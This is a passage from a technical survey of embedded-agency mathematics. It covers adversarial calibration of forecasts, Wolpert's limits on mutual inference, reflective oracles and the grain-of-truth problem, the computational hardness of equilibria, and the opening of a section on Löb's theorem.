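McCallum also offers a way around his own result, using two notions of closeness on the same collection of agents, a finer one when the agents act and a coarser one when other agents observe them. With this change, he argues, every continuous policy belongs to some agent. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) cautions that the construction needs a further condition, which does not follow from the existence of the map alone. The survey does not reproduce McCallum's proofs. McCallum concedes that his collection of agents is perhaps too large for practical use, since it is more than one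 order of infinity larger than the set of natural numbers.

Bauer and Hanson obtain a complete table by changing the logic instead. They construct a topos, a mathematical universe with its own rules of reasoning, in which the natural numbers map onto the space of all sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. The natural numbers can then serve as *X*, and Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's in a few lines. But the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false, fails in this universe, as does a weak form of the axiom of choice.

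The construction starts from a sequence of numbers that Joseph Miller discovered. Cantor's method for finding a number missing from a sequence requires choosing, for each entry, whether to move above or below it. A program has access to each entry only through a series of approximations, and near the threshold between the two choices, two series that approximate the same entry can lead to opposite choices. The missing number therefore depends on which approximations are used. Miller's sequence already contains every number that a program can compute from it without the result depending on the approximations.

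Continuity may not be the right requirement for agents. Garrabrant notes that the reflective oracle framework, which works with computability, already contains a true FairBot, and he thinks it may provide nearly all the benefits one would want from his space.

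## Can a forecaster be reliable against an agent that reacts to it?

An agent that acts exactly when it hears a probability of acting below ½ makes each day's forecast wrong. But people rarely judge a probability by a single day. They check whether, over many days with a forecast of 30 per cent, the event happened about 30 per cent of the time. A forecaster who faces the same agent every day can therefore try to predict each outcome correctly or to state probabilities that match the observed frequencies. A hostile agent can make her predictions much less accurate, but it has much less effect on how well her probabilities match the frequencies.

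### Guessing the outcome

Suppose an opponent controls a lamp, and each day the forecaster guesses whether it will be on. If he sees her guess before he acts, he does the opposite, and she is never right. Tossing a coin to choose her guess doesn't help, because he still waits to see the guess.

Now suppose he knows how she chooses her guess but has to set the lamp before he learns what it is. She guesses ON with probability *q*, so she is right with probability *q* if he turns the lamp on and 1 − *q* if he leaves it off. He picks whichever is smaller, so her chance of being right is at most ½, and she gets exactly ½ by setting *q* = ½. Over 1,000 days she can then expect about 500 correct guesses, give or take about 16. No method guarantees more, because he could toss a coin too, and then any guess is right half the time.

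This guarantee requires no knowledge of the opponent, but it weakens as the number of possible outcomes grows. If the lamp had ten colours, she could guarantee being right only one time in ten.

### Oakes's proof and Dawid's reply

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian, whose forecasts all follow from one prior by the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated, meaning that the forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run. That expectation may be wrong, because the prior may be a bad one. Dawid doubted that any prior would be calibrated whatever happened, but he didn't rule it out.

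Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved in a single page that it is impossible. In terms of the lamp, the opponent works out the day's forecast *x* and then turns the lamp on with probability

*f*(*x*) = *x* + ½ if *x* is at most ½, and 1 − *x* if *x* is above ½.

This function jumps at ½ and has no fixed point. If the forecaster says 30 per cent, the lamp is on 80 per cent of the time, and if she says 80 per cent, it is on 20 per cent of the time. Whichever forecast she keeps using, the share of those days when the lamp is on settles on a different number.

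Dawid's reply, also from 1985, gives a simpler construction, which *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, treats as the standard counterexample. The opponent is again the agent with a sharp threshold, who turns the lamp on if the forecast is below ½ and leaves it off otherwise, so every forecast is at least 50 points out. Errors against Oakes's rule can be much smaller. A forecaster who always says 51 per cent will find the lamp on 49 per cent of the time, an error of only two points.

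To measure this, Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, use a calibration score. After *T* days it is

*K* = Σ (*n*(*c*)/*T*) · |*a*(*c*) − *c*|

where the sum runs over all the forecasts *c* that the forecaster has used, *n*(*c*) is the number of days on which she used *c*, and *a*(*c*) is the share of those days on which the lamp was on. Perfect calibration gives a score of 0. Dawid's opponent keeps it at ½ or more for ever.

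If her method is deterministic, he can run it himself instead of seeing the forecast, as Scriven's machine does. If her method is also a program, the resulting sequence of lamp settings is computable, so a different program could predict it perfectly. Every deterministic forecaster therefore fails badly on some sequence, but they don't all fail on the same one.

### Keeping the draw private

Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever her opponent does. The opponent may know her method and everything that has happened so far, but he must choose each day's outcome before he learns which forecast she has drawn.

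Foster later found a simple procedure that needs very little randomness, since it only ever randomises between two neighbouring forecasts, such as 29.99 and 30.01 per cent. Suppose the forecaster uses only the forecasts 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent. For each forecast, she tallies how many more times the lamp was on than the forecast implied. The tally for 0 per cent can't be negative, and the tally for 100 per cent can't be positive. So either some tally is zero, and she uses that forecast, or there are two neighbours where the lower has a positive tally and the higher a negative one, and she randomises between them.

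Suppose the tally is +6 for 40 per cent and −3 for 50 per cent. She announces 40 per cent with probability ⅓ and 50 per cent with probability ⅔, so the forecast with the larger tally gets the smaller chance. Turning the lamp on would make the 40 per cent tally worse and the 50 per cent tally better, and leaving it off would do the reverse. Whichever he chooses, the expected harm and benefit almost cancel. The remaining harm shrinks as the forecasts get closer together, so a fine enough grid keeps the long-run score below any level she wants. Carvajal's *Statistical Calibration* gives a short version of Foster's proof, which relies on David Blackwell's theorem about repeated games.

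The method depends on keeping one random draw a day secret. If the opponent sees the draw before he acts, he can use Dawid's rule again. This is a serious restriction for an agent that forecasts itself, since the draw would have to stay hidden from the agent's own decision-making until the decision was made.

### Testing with smooth weights

A forecaster can also avoid the problem without keeping anything secret, if calibration is measured differently. Foster and Hart argue that the ordinary calibration score is too fine, because it separates days with a forecast of 30.01 per cent from days with a forecast of 29.99 per cent. In 2004 Sham Kakade and Foster proposed weak calibration, a criterion that pools nearby forecasts and that a deterministic forecaster can satisfy. Foster and Hart's smooth calibration is a more natural version of the same idea.

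Smooth calibration checks whether the weighted average forecast matches the weighted frequency of the event. For a test at forecast *c*, the weight of a day with forecast *c*′ falls gradually as *c*′ moves away from *c*. One choice is the tent function, whose weight is 1 − |*c*′ − *c*|/δ within a distance δ of *c* and zero beyond it.

Against Dawid's opponent, Foster and Hart's forecaster gives the lamp a 50.01 per cent chance of being on for odd days and 49.99 per cent for even days. The lamp is always off on odd days and lit on even days, so the ordinary calibration score is about 50 percentage points. Suppose the test instead averages over nearby forecasts, with a weight that falls linearly from 1 to zero at a distance of one point. Even days then have weight 0.98 in the test of the odd days' forecast. The weighted frequency is 0.98/1.98, or about 49.5 per cent, so the error falls from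 50 points to about half a point.

This trick works against one particular opponent, but Foster and Hart's theorem covers all opponents. For any tolerance and any limit on how steeply the weights may change, some deterministic method keeps the smoothed error within the tolerance from some day onwards, even if the opponent sees the entire history, the method and the day's forecast before he acts. The forecaster needs to remember only a fixed number of past days and can choose all her forecasts from a finite list.

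If the agent's reaction is a fixed continuous function of the forecast, smooth calibration also requires most forecasts to be close to fixed points of that function. The agent reacts in nearly the same way on days with nearly the same forecast, so averaging over those days cannot hide a large error. The forecaster finds these fixed points without being told how the agent reacts.

The choice between randomised forecasts and deterministic, smooth ones also matters when several agents forecast one another. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) compares players in a repeated game who respond to calibrated forecasts of each other's moves. With deterministic, smooth forecasts, the players are close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone, in almost every period. If they use Foster and Vohra's randomised forecasts instead, only the long-run average of play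 approaches an equilibrium, and a weaker kind of equilibrium.

### Choosing a forecast that no bet can beat

Vovk and colleagues reach a similar guarantee by representing the test as a gambler called Skeptic, who starts with one unit of money and bets against the forecasts. If he becomes rich without risking debt, the forecasts were bad. Each day has four steps.

1. Skeptic announces a continuous function *S*, which gives his stake for every forecast *p* that the forecaster might make. A positive stake is a bet that the lamp will be on, and a negative stake is a bet that it will be off.
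2. The forecaster looks for a *p* where *S*(*p*) = 0 and announces it. If *S* is positive everywhere she announces 1, and if it is negative everywhere she announces 0.
3. The opponent sees the forecast and sets the lamp. Let *y* be 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off.
4. Skeptic's money changes by *S*(*p*)(*y* − *p*).

Skeptic can never gain. If his stake is zero, he neither gains nor loses. If the forecast is 1 and his stake is positive, he loses the stake when the lamp is off and breaks even when it is on. If the forecast is 0 and his stake is negative, the same holds with on and off swapped. One of these cases always applies, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero.

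The forecaster chooses a fixed point of the function that takes *p* to *p* + *S*(*p*), with results above 1 cut to 1 and results below 0 raised to 0. She doesn't need to know how the opponent will react, because this function depends only on Skeptic's stakes, *S*.

To test calibration, Skeptic bets that past errors will recur. In a simplified version of the method, his stake at *p* is the sum of all past errors *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ, each weighted by exp(−(*p* − *p*ᵢ)²/4σ²), which is large only if *p*ᵢ is close to *p*. If the lamp was on more often than forecast on days when the forecast was near 30 per cent, he bets on ON when the forecast is near 30 per cent again. The forecaster then picks a *p* at which the weighted errors cancel out. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes such forecasts as correcting past mistakes rather than seeing the future.

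Vovk and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts nearly matched those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the share of ones so far. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began and rose again when the ones began, with a pause near ½. Against Dawid's opponent, the method's forecasts tend to ½. Each forecast still misses the outcome by about 50 percentage points, but no continuous test can detect this, and neither can an observer who reads the forecasts with limited precision.

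If Skeptic's stake can jump when the forecast reaches ½, the guarantee fails, and the forecaster probably has to randomise. But continuous bets are enough for many purposes. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) uses them to compete with experts whose advice depends continuously on the learner's own prediction. Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, also has a forecaster choose prices that continuous traders can't exploit.

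Searching for a zero can take a lot of computation when there are many outcomes. With two outcomes, Vovk and colleagues needed only ten rounds of halving the interval, but that shortcut isn't available with many. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) shows that an algorithm for weak calibration whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes and the precision would also provide a fast way to find approximate Nash equilibria. Computer scientists think such a method is unlikely to exist.

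### Two devices that predict each other

The opponents so far act to make the forecaster fail. Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* shows that accuracy has limits even without such an opponent. Let *U* be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on *U*. The setup function *X* gives the device's initial configuration, including the question it has to answer, and the conclusion function *Y* gives its answer, yes or no. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

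No device can infer its own conclusion, because neither yes nor no is a correct answer to "Will your answer be no?". *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives an example of the result for two devices. Someone asks Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is thinking "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right, however powerful their computers are.

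The theorem applies only if the devices are distinguishable, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Otherwise these two questions might never arise at the same time. The theorem also allows Bob to infer Alice's answers perfectly, so long as she can't infer his.

Wolpert's probabilistic version measures accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For two devices with two setups each, independent and equally likely, the accuracies ε₁ and ε₂ satisfy

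ε₁ε₂ ≤ ¼.

Both can reach an accuracy of ½ if each answers one of its two questions perfectly and the other at random, which makes each right 75 per cent of the time on average. The formulas in Wolpert's proof imply the stronger bound ε₁ + ε₂ ≤ 1. If Bob is perfect, then Alice can do no better than chance, though the product bound alone would allow her an accuracy of ¼.

Allowing error therefore weakens this limit to a trade-off between the two devices. The bound applies only to yes-or-no answers. Wolpert mentions that one could study devices that infer probabilities but does not develop the idea.

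### What calibration is worth

A forecaster can stay calibrated against an opponent who sees the forecast, provided that the test pools nearby forecasts, but it cannot stay accurate. A calibrated forecaster may also know very little. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Theoretical Economics*, give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between a 100 and a 0 per cent chance of rain, while another says 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first identifies which days it will rain.

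If the test pools all forecasts, a forecaster can pass it while getting every forecast wrong. Vovk and colleagues consider a forecaster who only has to match the overall frequency. She can forecast 1 whenever the lamp has been on more times than her past forecasts add up to, and 0 whenever it has been on fewer times. Against Dawid's opponent, her forecasts run 1, 0, 1, 0 and the outcomes run 0, 1, 0, 1, so her average forecast is exactly right even though each forecast is as wrong as possible. A test with narrower weights rejects this sequence, but against the same opponent it still passes forecasts that alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%.

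A forecaster who knows Dawid's rule knows that the lamp will stay off when she announces 50.01 per cent. Her record passes the smooth test, but she doesn't believe the number she announces. She can announce a probability she believes if the opponent has to act before he learns it, or if his reaction has a fixed point. If he reads the forecast exactly and reacts at a sharp threshold, she can keep a good record only by announcing numbers she knows are wrong.

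## How do reflective oracles let a program predict itself?

An agent with a sharp threshold at ½ can make a forecast of ½ correct by tossing a coin when it receives that forecast, but it doesn't have to. A reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs consult about one another and themselves, supplies the randomness instead. When the oracle answers a borderline question at random, the programs that depend on the answer also behave randomly, at exactly the rate that makes the oracle correct.

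*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced these oracles to deal with programs that try to predict each other. Suppose two programs play matching pennies, and each has unlimited computing power and the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever makes a move.

More powerful machines don't remove the difficulty. In computability theory, an oracle is a device that answers questions no program can answer by itself. A halting oracle tells a program whether any ordinary program will halt. A program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but it cannot in general predict another program that also has the halting oracle. A stronger oracle makes those programs predictable, but the same problem then arises for programs that use the stronger oracle. Kusum (2026), in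 *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that ideal predictors have this problem with any deterministic oracle. An oracle that answers questions about the programs that use it has to be able to randomise.

### What the oracle answers

A query names a program *T*, an input *x* and a threshold *p*, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks whether *T*, given *x*, outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. *T* may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle. Let λ(1|*x*) and λ(0|*x*) be the probabilities that *T* outputs 1 and 0 when it runs with this oracle. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

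- it always answers yes when λ(1|*x*) > *p*, and
- it always answers no when λ(0|*x*) > 1 − *p*.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses this form. The 2015 definition is the same except that its queries have no separate input. If *T* is certain to output either 0 or 1, the second condition means that λ(1|*x*) is below *p*. When λ(1|*x*) equals *p*, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer yes, no, or either at random. Each call uses fresh randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

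If *T* outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle must answer yes at a threshold of 0.69 and no at 0.71, but it may answer either way at 0.7. A program can therefore estimate *T*'s probability without running *T*, by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it. Ten queries narrow the interval to a width of about a thousandth.

### A program that does the opposite

A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. It refers to itself in the query using the same technique as a quine. If the oracle answers yes with probability *r*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*.

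If *r* were below ½, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making *r* equal to 1. If *r* were above ½, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer no every time, making *r* equal to 0. So *r* must be ½. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at that threshold the oracle is allowed to randomise.

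The oracle's rate depends on the program. If the program queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives *r* = 0.7, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

A program could try to detect the oracle's randomising by repeatedly asking whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½. The oracle gives mixed answers only at equality, so if the program receives both yes and no, that probability is exactly ½. Suppose the program asks 100 times, outputs 0 if every answer is yes and outputs 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers yes with probability *r*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*^100. This again has to equal ½, so *r* is about 99.3 per cent. In half of its runs, the program receives at least one no and is then certain to output 1. This doesn't contradict the oracle, because its answers are about the probability before any of them were given,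 which is still ½.

For some programs, more than one value of *r* is consistent. If a program outputs 1 when the oracle answers yes and 0 when it answers no, then *r* can be 0, ½ or 1. Similarly, either a forecast of a bank run or a forecast of no bank run could be self-fulfilling. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and their predictions differ for some programs.

### Why such an oracle exists

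The oracle in these examples had to answer only one query correctly, but a real reflective oracle has to answer infinitely many, and the correct answer to each may depend on the answers to others. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. Their proof uses Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional extension of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't cover an agent with a sharp threshold, because the agent's reaction jumps over the diagonal. Kakutani's theorem covers functions that return a set of permitted values instead of a single value. At the threshold the oracle may answer with any probability, so every value from 0 to 1 is permitted there. This fills the jump with a vertical line, and the completed graph has to cross the diagonal. The theorem requires the graph to include its limit points and each set of permitted values to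 be convex, meaning that any value between two permitted values is also permitted.

For the full oracle, imagine a table that gives every query a probability of the answer yes and every program a probability of outputting 1. The numbers in it can be anything at first. The proof then gives rules for revising them:

- a query's entry becomes 1 if its program's listed probability is above the threshold and 0 if it is below, and may become anything if the two are equal;
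- a program that halts at once gets 1 or 0, according to its output;
- a program whose next step is an ordinary calculation gets the probability listed for the state in which that step leaves it;
- a program whose next step is a coin toss or a call to the oracle gets the average of the probabilities listed for the possible next states, weighted by how likely they are.

If the rules permit a table to stay unchanged, it gives the answers of a reflective oracle. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one such table exists but gives no method for finding one.

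### Programs that never halt

If a program is stuck in a loop, the rules require only that each of its states have the same probability as the next, so any probability satisfies them. The oracle therefore treats the program as if it had an output, with a probability that the program doesn't determine.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes at thresholds below 0.3 and no at thresholds above 0.5. Leike and colleagues allow any answer in between. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) requires a single cutoff *q*, from 0.3 to 0.5, where the answers change from yes to no. With more than two possible outputs, each output has its own cutoff, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. Either way, the oracle divides the missing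 20 per cent among the outputs, so every program gets a proper probability distribution.

Because of this freedom, a reflective oracle doesn't solve the halting problem. One could try to test whether a program halts by writing a second program that runs the first and then outputs 1. If the first program halts, the oracle must answer that the second is certain to output 1, but it may give the same answer if the first program runs forever. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can decide halting correctly with every reflective oracle.

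### Matching pennies with an oracle

A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating its opponent. Let *u*₁ and *u*₀ be the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player in Fallenstein and colleagues' construction writes an auxiliary program that outputs 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is more than ½. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if the answer is no. The fraction is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, but then the player loses nothing whichever it takes.

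Suppose Ann wins at matching pennies if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that Ann and Ben play heads. Ann wins with probability *b* if she plays heads and 1 − *b* if she plays tails, so her fraction is *b*. Ben's is 1 − *a*. Ann therefore asks the oracle whether *b* is above ½, and Ben asks whether *a* is below ½.

If *b* were above ½, Ann would always play heads, so Ben would always play tails and *b* would be 0. If *b* were below ½, Ann would always play tails, so Ben would always play heads and *b* would be 1. So *b* is ½, and a similar argument shows that *a* is ½ too. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Ann and Ben reach it without coins because the oracle's answers supply all the randomness.

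Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, when players choose their actions this way, their action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. Every Nash equilibrium of a game, including the bad ones, comes from some reflective oracle.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Ann and Ben know each other's programs, but most players have to learn how their opponents behave. A Bayesian player starts with a prior over the opponents' possible strategies and updates it as the game goes on. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that, in an infinitely repeated game, such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

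The condition is hard to meet because the other players are also Bayesian and choose their own best responses. The set of strategies that players consider possible must therefore contain the best responses to beliefs about that set. Finding a large set with this property is the grain-of-truth problem.

Small sets with this property are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen day, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these it faces, its best response is also in the set. But Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks the property because best responses now fall outside the set. The set of all computable strategies has a similar problem. A player that considers all of them possible usually needs more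 computing power than any of them has, so its own strategy isn't computable.

Two results suggested that no rich set would work. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise them, John Nachbar's papers of 1997 and 2005 show that, in a class of repeated games, no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once:

- players learn to predict one another;
- the set is closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions;
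- a nearly best response is always available in the set;
- for every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 result concerns games with randomly perturbed payoffs. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Adding small random amounts from a continuous range to the payoffs makes the probability of exact equality zero. The players then don't randomise, so either they fail to predict each other or one of them passes up a certain win.

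### How the oracle supplies a large set

Leike and colleagues solve this by fixing one reflective oracle and taking the set of all strategies that a program can compute using that oracle. This set includes all computable strategies and the players' best responses.

1. The oracle completes every program into a proper strategy, so one can list the whole set by listing programs.
2. A mixture of all the strategies on the list, weighted by a prior, can itself be computed with the oracle. The program that does this has to know its own earlier predictions. It gets them by asking the oracle about itself, on a shorter history.
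3. The oracle can compare the values of any two actions, as Ann and Ben's does, so a best response to the mixture is also in the set.

Leike's longer treatment, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states the same result. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the three-author 2016 paper, later found that the paper had neither fully formulated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It had concentrated on players who don't know what game they are in. Their new paper constructs the set of strategies explicitly, proves the result for known games and extends the oracle to more than two actions. It had not yet appeared in a journal when Wyeth announced it in *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*.

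Nachbar's result doesn't apply to the set, because the set fails its condition about deterministic strategies. The proof is a diagonal argument. If the programs are numbered, a strategy can ask the oracle on day *t* what program *t* would do, and then do the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the set is some program *n*, and on day *n* it takes an action to which the diagonal strategy gives zero probability. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but it may lie outside the set.

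Wyeth and colleagues reply to Foster and Young that their own set is countable and their games have computable payoffs, whereas almost all real numbers are uncomputable. A random perturbation therefore almost certainly produces a game that their theorem doesn't cover. They add that the way the oracle completes programs that don't halt can influence the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value. This reconciles the two theorems, but it doesn't show that players with randomly perturbed payoffs would learn to predict each other.

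### What converges, and under which conditions

For a known game, Wyeth and colleagues' theorem has the following conditions:

- the players repeat a single round for ever, and its payoffs are computable;
- each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move the others make;
- each player's belief about each opponent is the mixture over the whole set of strategies, held independently for different opponents;
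- each player uses a best response to these beliefs that is computable with the shared oracle.

Then, for any ε above 0, there is almost surely a time after which the players behave almost as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. The players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, contrary to what the 2016 paper claimed.

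If Ann and Ben play matching pennies under these conditions and care about almost nothing beyond the current round, each ends up playing heads about half the time. Neither expects this of the other at the start. Ann might exploit a habit of Ben's for a while, but he also considers her strategy possible, so he learns to predict her too.

Bayesian players may never reach an equilibrium if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Ann repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, while Ben always plays heads. Ann wins two rounds in three. She could win every round by always playing heads, and Ben could win every round by playing the opposite of her sequence. Neither tries anything else, because each has a prior under which leaving the current pattern almost certainly means getting nothing ever again. They never test this belief, so their experience never contradicts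 it. Both priors contain a grain of truth, but that only ensures that players learn the consequences of what they actually do.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap. A player who uses it draws one hypothesis about the world at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. It therefore eventually tries actions it would otherwise avoid as too risky. Wyeth and colleagues consider games in which all players do this, with priors that add up to 1 and that a program can compute to any chosen precision. They prove that in any computable game, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The players needn't know at the start that they have opponents. The result covers only situations that arise in play, because players can't learn how others would have behaved in situations that never came up.

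*attacking the grain of truth problem using bayes savage* accepts that reflective oracles show the problem is solvable, but objects that Thompson sampling has to devote long stretches of play to exploration before it converges. Neither convergence theorem gives the time the players need to converge.

### No algorithm can stand in for the oracle

Since the oracle is imaginary, its use to an embedded agent depends on how well a real program can imitate it. Suppose an algorithm could estimate the probability that some particular reflective oracle answers yes to any given query, always with an error of less than ½. A program could then run this algorithm on the query "Do I output 1 with probability greater than ½?" and output 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise.

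This program always halts and uses no randomness, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1. Neither value is at the threshold, so by the definition of a reflective oracle the correct answer must be a definite yes or no. If it is yes, the oracle answers yes with probability 1, so the estimate is above ½ and the program outputs 0, which makes the correct answer no. If it is no, the estimate is below ½ and the program outputs 1, which makes the correct answer yes. Both cases are contradictory, so the algorithm cannot exist.

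Leike and colleagues use this construction, with an error of ⅓, in their proof about halting, and remark that a similar argument shows reflective oracles are uncomputable. No algorithm can guarantee an error below ½. This bound cannot be improved, because an algorithm that always says ½, though useless, is never wrong by more than ½.

The earlier program that did the opposite of the oracle's answer caused no contradiction, because it received only a random answer and not the probability behind it. Even if a program queries the oracle 100 times, it gets only 100 random answers, and the oracle can adjust its probability to be consistent with what the program does. If an algorithm replaced the oracle, a program could compute the probability itself and react to it with a sharp threshold and no randomness. The two cases differ in the same way as an opponent who knows only a forecaster's method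 and one who also sees the forecast.

### Guesses that converge

Leike and colleagues nevertheless prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all queries. At stage *k*, it gives each of the first *k* queries a probability that is a multiple of 1/2^*k*, then runs the programs for *k* steps to check that they don't yet contradict these answers. If the answers pass, it refines them at stage *k* + 1. If it cannot refine them without a contradiction, it goes back and tries others. Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, and at least one sequence of choices never fails because a reflective oracle exists. So the algorithm eventually stops revising its choice at each stage, and its answers converge.

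This is compatible with the impossibility proof because nobody can compute how long to wait. Suppose a program runs the search for a million steps, looks at the current guess about itself and does the opposite. That guess is wrong by at least ½. The search corrects it only after running the program to the end, and by then the program has already acted. The same argument works for any other computable deadline, including one that depends on the query.

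The diagonal limit still holds if an algorithm has to give its answer with a guaranteed error below ½, but not if its guesses only have to converge. Convergence is little help to an agent that has to act by a certain time, since the agent can't tell whether the search will later reverse its current guess about itself.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

The impossibility proof relies on queries about all programs. Fallenstein and colleagues also consider finite collections of queries about programs that consult the oracle only about one another and a limited number of times. An algorithm can compute suitable answers to these queries by turning them into a game and finding a Nash equilibrium.

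Each query becomes a player in a game, and the player's probability of choosing action 1 is the oracle's probability of answering yes. If a program may make the same query several times, the game also needs copies of that player so that each call gets an independent answer. Each copy plays a variant of matching pennies against an extra player, which forces the copy to use the same probability as the original. With *n* queries and at most *B* calls, the game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players, so ten queries with up to three calls would need 70.

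The conversion also works in the other direction, since an oracle that is reflective on the players' queries gives a Nash equilibrium of their game. Answering the queries is therefore as hard as finding equilibria. The relevant class of problems is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in the 1990s. In a typical PPAD problem, we know one end of a path through an enormous network and must find the other end, which is guaranteed to exist. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found a fast method for every PPAD problem, though no proof rules one out.

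In the 2000s, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding Nash equilibria is PPAD-hard, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then showed that this holds even for two players. That left open whether rough answers are easy to find. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2015 that, for some fixed ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is still PPAD-hard in games with many players, even if each player has two actions and interacts with at most three others. In such games, a small error in the oracle's answers lowers each player's payoff only slightly, so approximating the answers to within some fixed error must be hard too.

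Two-player games are somewhat easier to approximate. A known algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in time that grows faster than any power of the number of actions but much more slowly than an exponential. Rubinstein showed in 2016 that this running time is close to the best possible if PPAD problems take exponential time. These are worst-case results, and many games, such as matching pennies, take only a few lines to solve. For programs of this restricted kind, self-prediction is therefore possible but can take a lot of computing time.

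### One oracle for everybody

The equilibrium results assume that all players consult the same oracle. Suppose Ann and Ben are driving towards each other on a narrow road, and each has to steer left or right. They pass safely if they both choose left or both choose right. Both outcomes are equilibria, so some reflective oracles predict that both will go left and others predict that both will go right.

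If Ann has an oracle of the first kind and Ben has one of the second, Ann goes left, Ben goes right and they crash. Both oracles are consistent. Ann's oracle correctly describes what Ben's program would do if it consulted her oracle, but Ben's program consults his. In matching pennies the mismatch would do no harm, because every reflective oracle has both players choose heads with probability ½. Each player would still have to keep the oracle's answer secret until both had moved.

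Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Fallenstein and colleagues assume more, since in their model the world also runs on a program that can consult the players' oracle.

An agent that predicts only itself has less need for agreement. Wyeth and colleagues think it sensible for such an agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. They use this to construct a version of Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related oracle that answers questions about the agent's own universal predictor. The environment doesn't have to consult the oracle, but a program with the oracle must be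 able to simulate the environment, which is possible for every computable environment.

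## Can an agent trust its own reasoning without certainty?

An agent with a reflective oracle can find out what it will conclude before it does the reasoning. Other agents often have to rely on reasoning that hasn't happened yet, such as when they leave a decision to their later selves or hand control to a better program they have written. To justify this reliance by proof, an agent must prove that whatever the later reasoner proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents this if the later reasoner uses the same axioms.

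### Why a system can't vouch for its own proofs

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system that can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true") can also prove P. His proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. If L has a proof, the system can also prove □L → P, because L is equivalent to it.
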